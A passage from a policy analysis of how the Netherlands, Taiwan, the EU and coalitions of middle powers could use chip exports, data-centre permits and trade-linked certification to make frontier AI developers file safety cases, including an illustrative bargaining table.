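EU law lets a member state require export licences, on public security grounds, for goods with possible military uses that are not on the EU's common list. The Netherlands began restricting exports of some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export two more of these models, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

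The Dutch government could plausibly argue that a model capable of attacking Dutch hospitals threatens public security. But ASML sells to TSMC, not to OpenAI. An export licence would have to make TSMC promise to make chips only for developers with an approved safety case, and Nvidia and the cloud companies would have to impose the same condition on their own customers. American export rules do follow goods through foreign factories in this way, but the Dutch foreign ministry has called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

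Taiwan is closer to the developers in the supply chain and could require a licence for exports of finished AI chips. In September 2025 it announced controls on chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over its representative office there, then suspended them within days to allow talks. South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods. Both governments would still have to work out which developer would use each chip, and most chips go to cloud companies with many customers.

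### How slowly a cut-off would bite

Cutting off memory would hurt soonest, because every leading AI chip needs it. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the American research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. If TSMC stopped deliveries, developers would run short of chips within months. If ASML stopped selling new EUV machines, developers might not notice for years, because TSMC could keep using the machines it has. Refusing to maintain those machines would have a faster effect.

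Even if the supplier withheld all new chips, developers could train and release their next model on the chips they already owned, though the shortage would grow over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer's total capacity would otherwise grow at that pace, a complete halt would leave it with half of what it had planned after seven months, and about 30% after a year. That loss is severe, but it would come too slowly to enforce a decision about a model that will be obsolete in four months.

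Buyers also find ways around a cut-off. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, yet China's best models are only months behind American ones. Smuggled chips helped, and by Epoch AI's median estimate they made up about a third of China's total AI computing power through 2025.

Japan tried to use chip materials as leverage in July 2019, when it tightened export licences for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. The companies found other suppliers or waited for licences, and production continued. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. The controls may have contributed to that offer, which came nearly four years after they were imposed.

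### American technology and protection

All these suppliers depend on the United States. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and TSMC needs American design software and factory equipment. Taiwan buys American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. A government that withheld chips from American developers would risk losing American technology or military support, as well as sales.

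Washington could respond with a law like the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress. Stanciuc reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to copy American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill is about China, but Congress could write a similar one to keep supplies flowing to American developers.

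Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, estimates that China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and warns that Beijing might retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing machines in China. The Dutch government has tried to resist the bill without breaking with Washington. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week in June that it lobbied against the bill, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. In November the Dutch trade minister said he would work with the EU on possible countermeasures if the bill became law, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

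Chip supply may therefore be more useful to Europe as a deterrent than as a way to enforce an approval rule. If the United States threatened tariffs over such a rule, the EU could point out that American developers depend on chips made with Dutch machines. The EU could make that threat without tracing chips, but it would have to be willing to carry it out.

### Where frontier models run

Developers seldom disclose where they train and run each model, so the location of AI chips has to serve as a rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives figures for 2025 that leave only about 11% for those countries, including less than 5% for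 the EU.

The share of frontier training outside the United States and China is probably lower still. Training needs huge numbers of chips in one place, and the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI has found are all American. Its database covers an estimated 46% of global capacity and consists mostly of American sites, so it may have missed some large foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a country's chips may also be used for other work. Everyday use of AI models is easier to spread across smaller sites than training is, so more of it may take place outside those two countries.

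### What a country with data centres could ask for

A government could attach a safety condition to a building permit, a grid connection or the right to operate. Developers might accept demanding conditions in return for faster approval. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, starting a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The safety case in the earlier worked example costs far less, at $20 million. The Carnegie study suggests that governments should offer faster approval in exchange for clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments, and a government could add a safety case to that list.

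To affect a release, the condition would have to cover more than the models run in the host country. If Norway banned only the operation of unapproved models on Norwegian soil, a developer could run its older models there and its newest one in Texas. Copying a model to another site takes hours, and no chips would have to move if both sites were busy anyway. Norway would have to make the developer promise either not to offer an unapproved model to Norwegians from any site or not to release one anywhere. A developer might agree to the first promise for a good enough site, but it would probably build elsewhere to avoid the second, since the delay would cost it sales in every country.

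A government's bargaining position improves once a company has invested in its country. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Governments have, for example, raised taxes on mines and oilfields after foreign companies built them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw a comparison with OPEC, the oil producers' group, and think that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch the machines off.

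But investors know this too, and may demand guarantees or choose a country with a more predictable government. Computer equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and the owner can eventually ship it out. The United States also has some control over how foreign sites use American chips. Reiners reports that the Commerce Department has moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using data centres abroad.

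Recent proposals mostly use data centres to bargain for access to models, not for safety. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed "compute-for-access" deals, in which a country builds data centres and developers guarantee it their frontier models on terms at least as good as American customers get. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, similarly argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. Such deals could indirectly help an approval rule, because a developer that withheld a model in protest at the rule would break its contract, unless the contract made an exception for new laws. The guarantee would do little, however, if the US government ordered the developer to stop serving foreigners.

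### The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues

Importing states could also act together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which countries enforce common rules by restricting trade with countries that lack them. States would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards. It would certify countries, rather than companies, once they had put the standards into their own law and shown that they could enforce them.

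In one version of the standards, each country would require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Before building a model, a developer would describe its training data, methods and hardware to the national regulator, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. A model's licence would cover both development and release. The example threshold is 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's, though the scheme's designers expected it to change over time. Data centres with more than about 1,000 chips could not serve unlicensed developers. A small country without its own experts could ask the international organisation to inspect companies for it.

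Certified countries would then ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Governments normally need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but this scheme would make punishment the default, which they would need political will to override.

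Shipping already works in a similar way. Countries can detain ships from a state that falls short of international standards, or refuse them entry to port. Trager and colleagues also cite research suggesting that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

Under the scheme, importing states would give the United States a reason to license OpenAI, but they could not approve American models themselves. If the United States refused to join, members would have to ban its models and everything that companies had made with them, which by now includes a great deal of software. Few governments would accept that, so the threat is hard to believe. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, a cascade of others could follow. They suggest that a small group could start the scheme and admit others later, but it would face the same problem until a host state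 joined.

### What middle powers have proposed since

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, revived interest in joint action with a speech at Davos in January 2026. He said middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, should not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies), according to Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026). At an AI summit in India, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe argued that middle powers could shape AI safety by pooling their resources and market influence, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

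These proposals are still vague about what a coalition would require. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa where experts wanted middle powers to set up an authority over AI companies, perhaps led by Canada. One policy adviser at the meeting said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back it up. Carney had reportedly agreed that week that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

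Other proposals call for middle powers to build their own frontier model. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* points to more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity and to the many leading researchers from other countries. Uppsala University (2026) argues that such a partnership would guarantee its members access to its models and influence over how they were trained. A good joint model would also substitute for any model a developer withheld. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match them.

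A coalition that demanded safety cases would have almost no existing law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions were binding. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Many had set up bodies that could study models, but almost none of those bodies had the power to act on their findings.

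### How pooling changes the developer's choice

In the bargaining model, a developer weighs its profit against *K*, the cost of the safety case, and *S*, the expected cost of other states copying the rule. Pooling raises that profit and can also reduce *S*.

The table uses the same illustrative figures as before and assumes that members accept a single joint review. The ten small states each account for 0.5% of worldwide profit, and their rule is as likely to spread as the EU's. The large coalition consists of the EU and the other states that might otherwise have copied its rule. Those other states account for 20% of worldwide profit.

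| | Ten small states | EU alone | EU and likely copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit at stake | $50m | $150m | $350m |
| **New model every 12 months** | | | |
| Expected profit from filing | $405m | $1,215m | $2,835m |
| *K* + *S* | $332m | $332m | $20m |
| Developer's better choice | File | File | File |
| **New model every 4 months** | | | |
| Expected profit from filing | $45m | $135m | $315m |
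| *K* + *S* | $268m | $268m | $20m |
| Developer's better choice | Withhold | Withhold | File |

A developer would refuse to file with any one of the ten small states, but it would file with all ten together for a model that lasted a year. It would file with the large coalition even for a model that lasted four months, which it would not do for the EU alone. The coalition's larger market helps, but the fall in *S* matters more. Staying out of the EU alone may discourage other governments from copying the rule, but once those governments have joined the coalition, staying out can't protect the developer's sales in their markets.

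The developer might still refuse because it fears that the coalition would demand more next time. In the four-month case, it would refuse if it expected those later demands to cost it more than $295 million.

A coalition of importing states would need a joint review, because the developer would otherwise face a separate set of questions and deadlines from each member. Medicines regulators in Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland already divide some drug reviews among themselves, although each makes its own decision. The coalition could share the work in the same way, but the developer would wait for the slowest member unless the members agreed on a common deadline.

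### Why a member might leave

Suppose the new model is worth $50 million a month to a small member country, and substitutes provide 80% of that. Each month of waiting then costs the country $10 million. If the model lasts a year and the developer files, the country can expect to wait 3.9 months, which costs about $39 million. If the developer withholds the model from the whole coalition, the cost rises to $120 million. A member that left could avoid these losses, and it would still benefit if the remaining members' review led the developer to fix a dangerous fault. Members would therefore be most tempted to leave during a standoff, which is also when the coalition would most need them.

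A developer could encourage countries to drop the rule by offering an early launch to the first one that did. This would cost the developer little, because it would make money on every sale there. The US government could add rewards of its own, since it now helps choose the trusted partners that get models early (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). It could also threaten the remaining members with tariffs, one at a time.

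No coalition has yet faced this test, but governments have shown that they want early access. Crawford and colleagues report that after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, Canada, the EU, Japan and others sought access to it to protect themselves against cyberattacks. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have a more drastic plan, under which middle powers would use threats to restrain American AI development. Leicht sees "great rewards for defection" in that plan. He also doubts that foreign rules can restrain American developers, because a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to intervene.

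With the illustrative figures, the large coalition could lose members accounting for about 14% of worldwide profit and still get a filing for a four-month model, as long as states accounting for about 6% stayed alongside the EU. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a country that has just left is as likely as before to adopt the rule later. But each departure would make the next one easier to defend at home, so the remaining non-EU share might fall below 6%.

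Trade penalties like the ones Trager and colleagues propose would make leaving an agreement more expensive. The EU has a simpler safeguard, because its rules for general-purpose models already bind 27 countries. If the AI Act required approval, France could not lawfully admit an unapproved model on its own, even if French companies wanted it. Its ministers would have to persuade the other governments and the European Parliament to change the law. Britain, Canada or Japan could agree to recognise the EU's reviews, but they could withdraw much more easily than France could.
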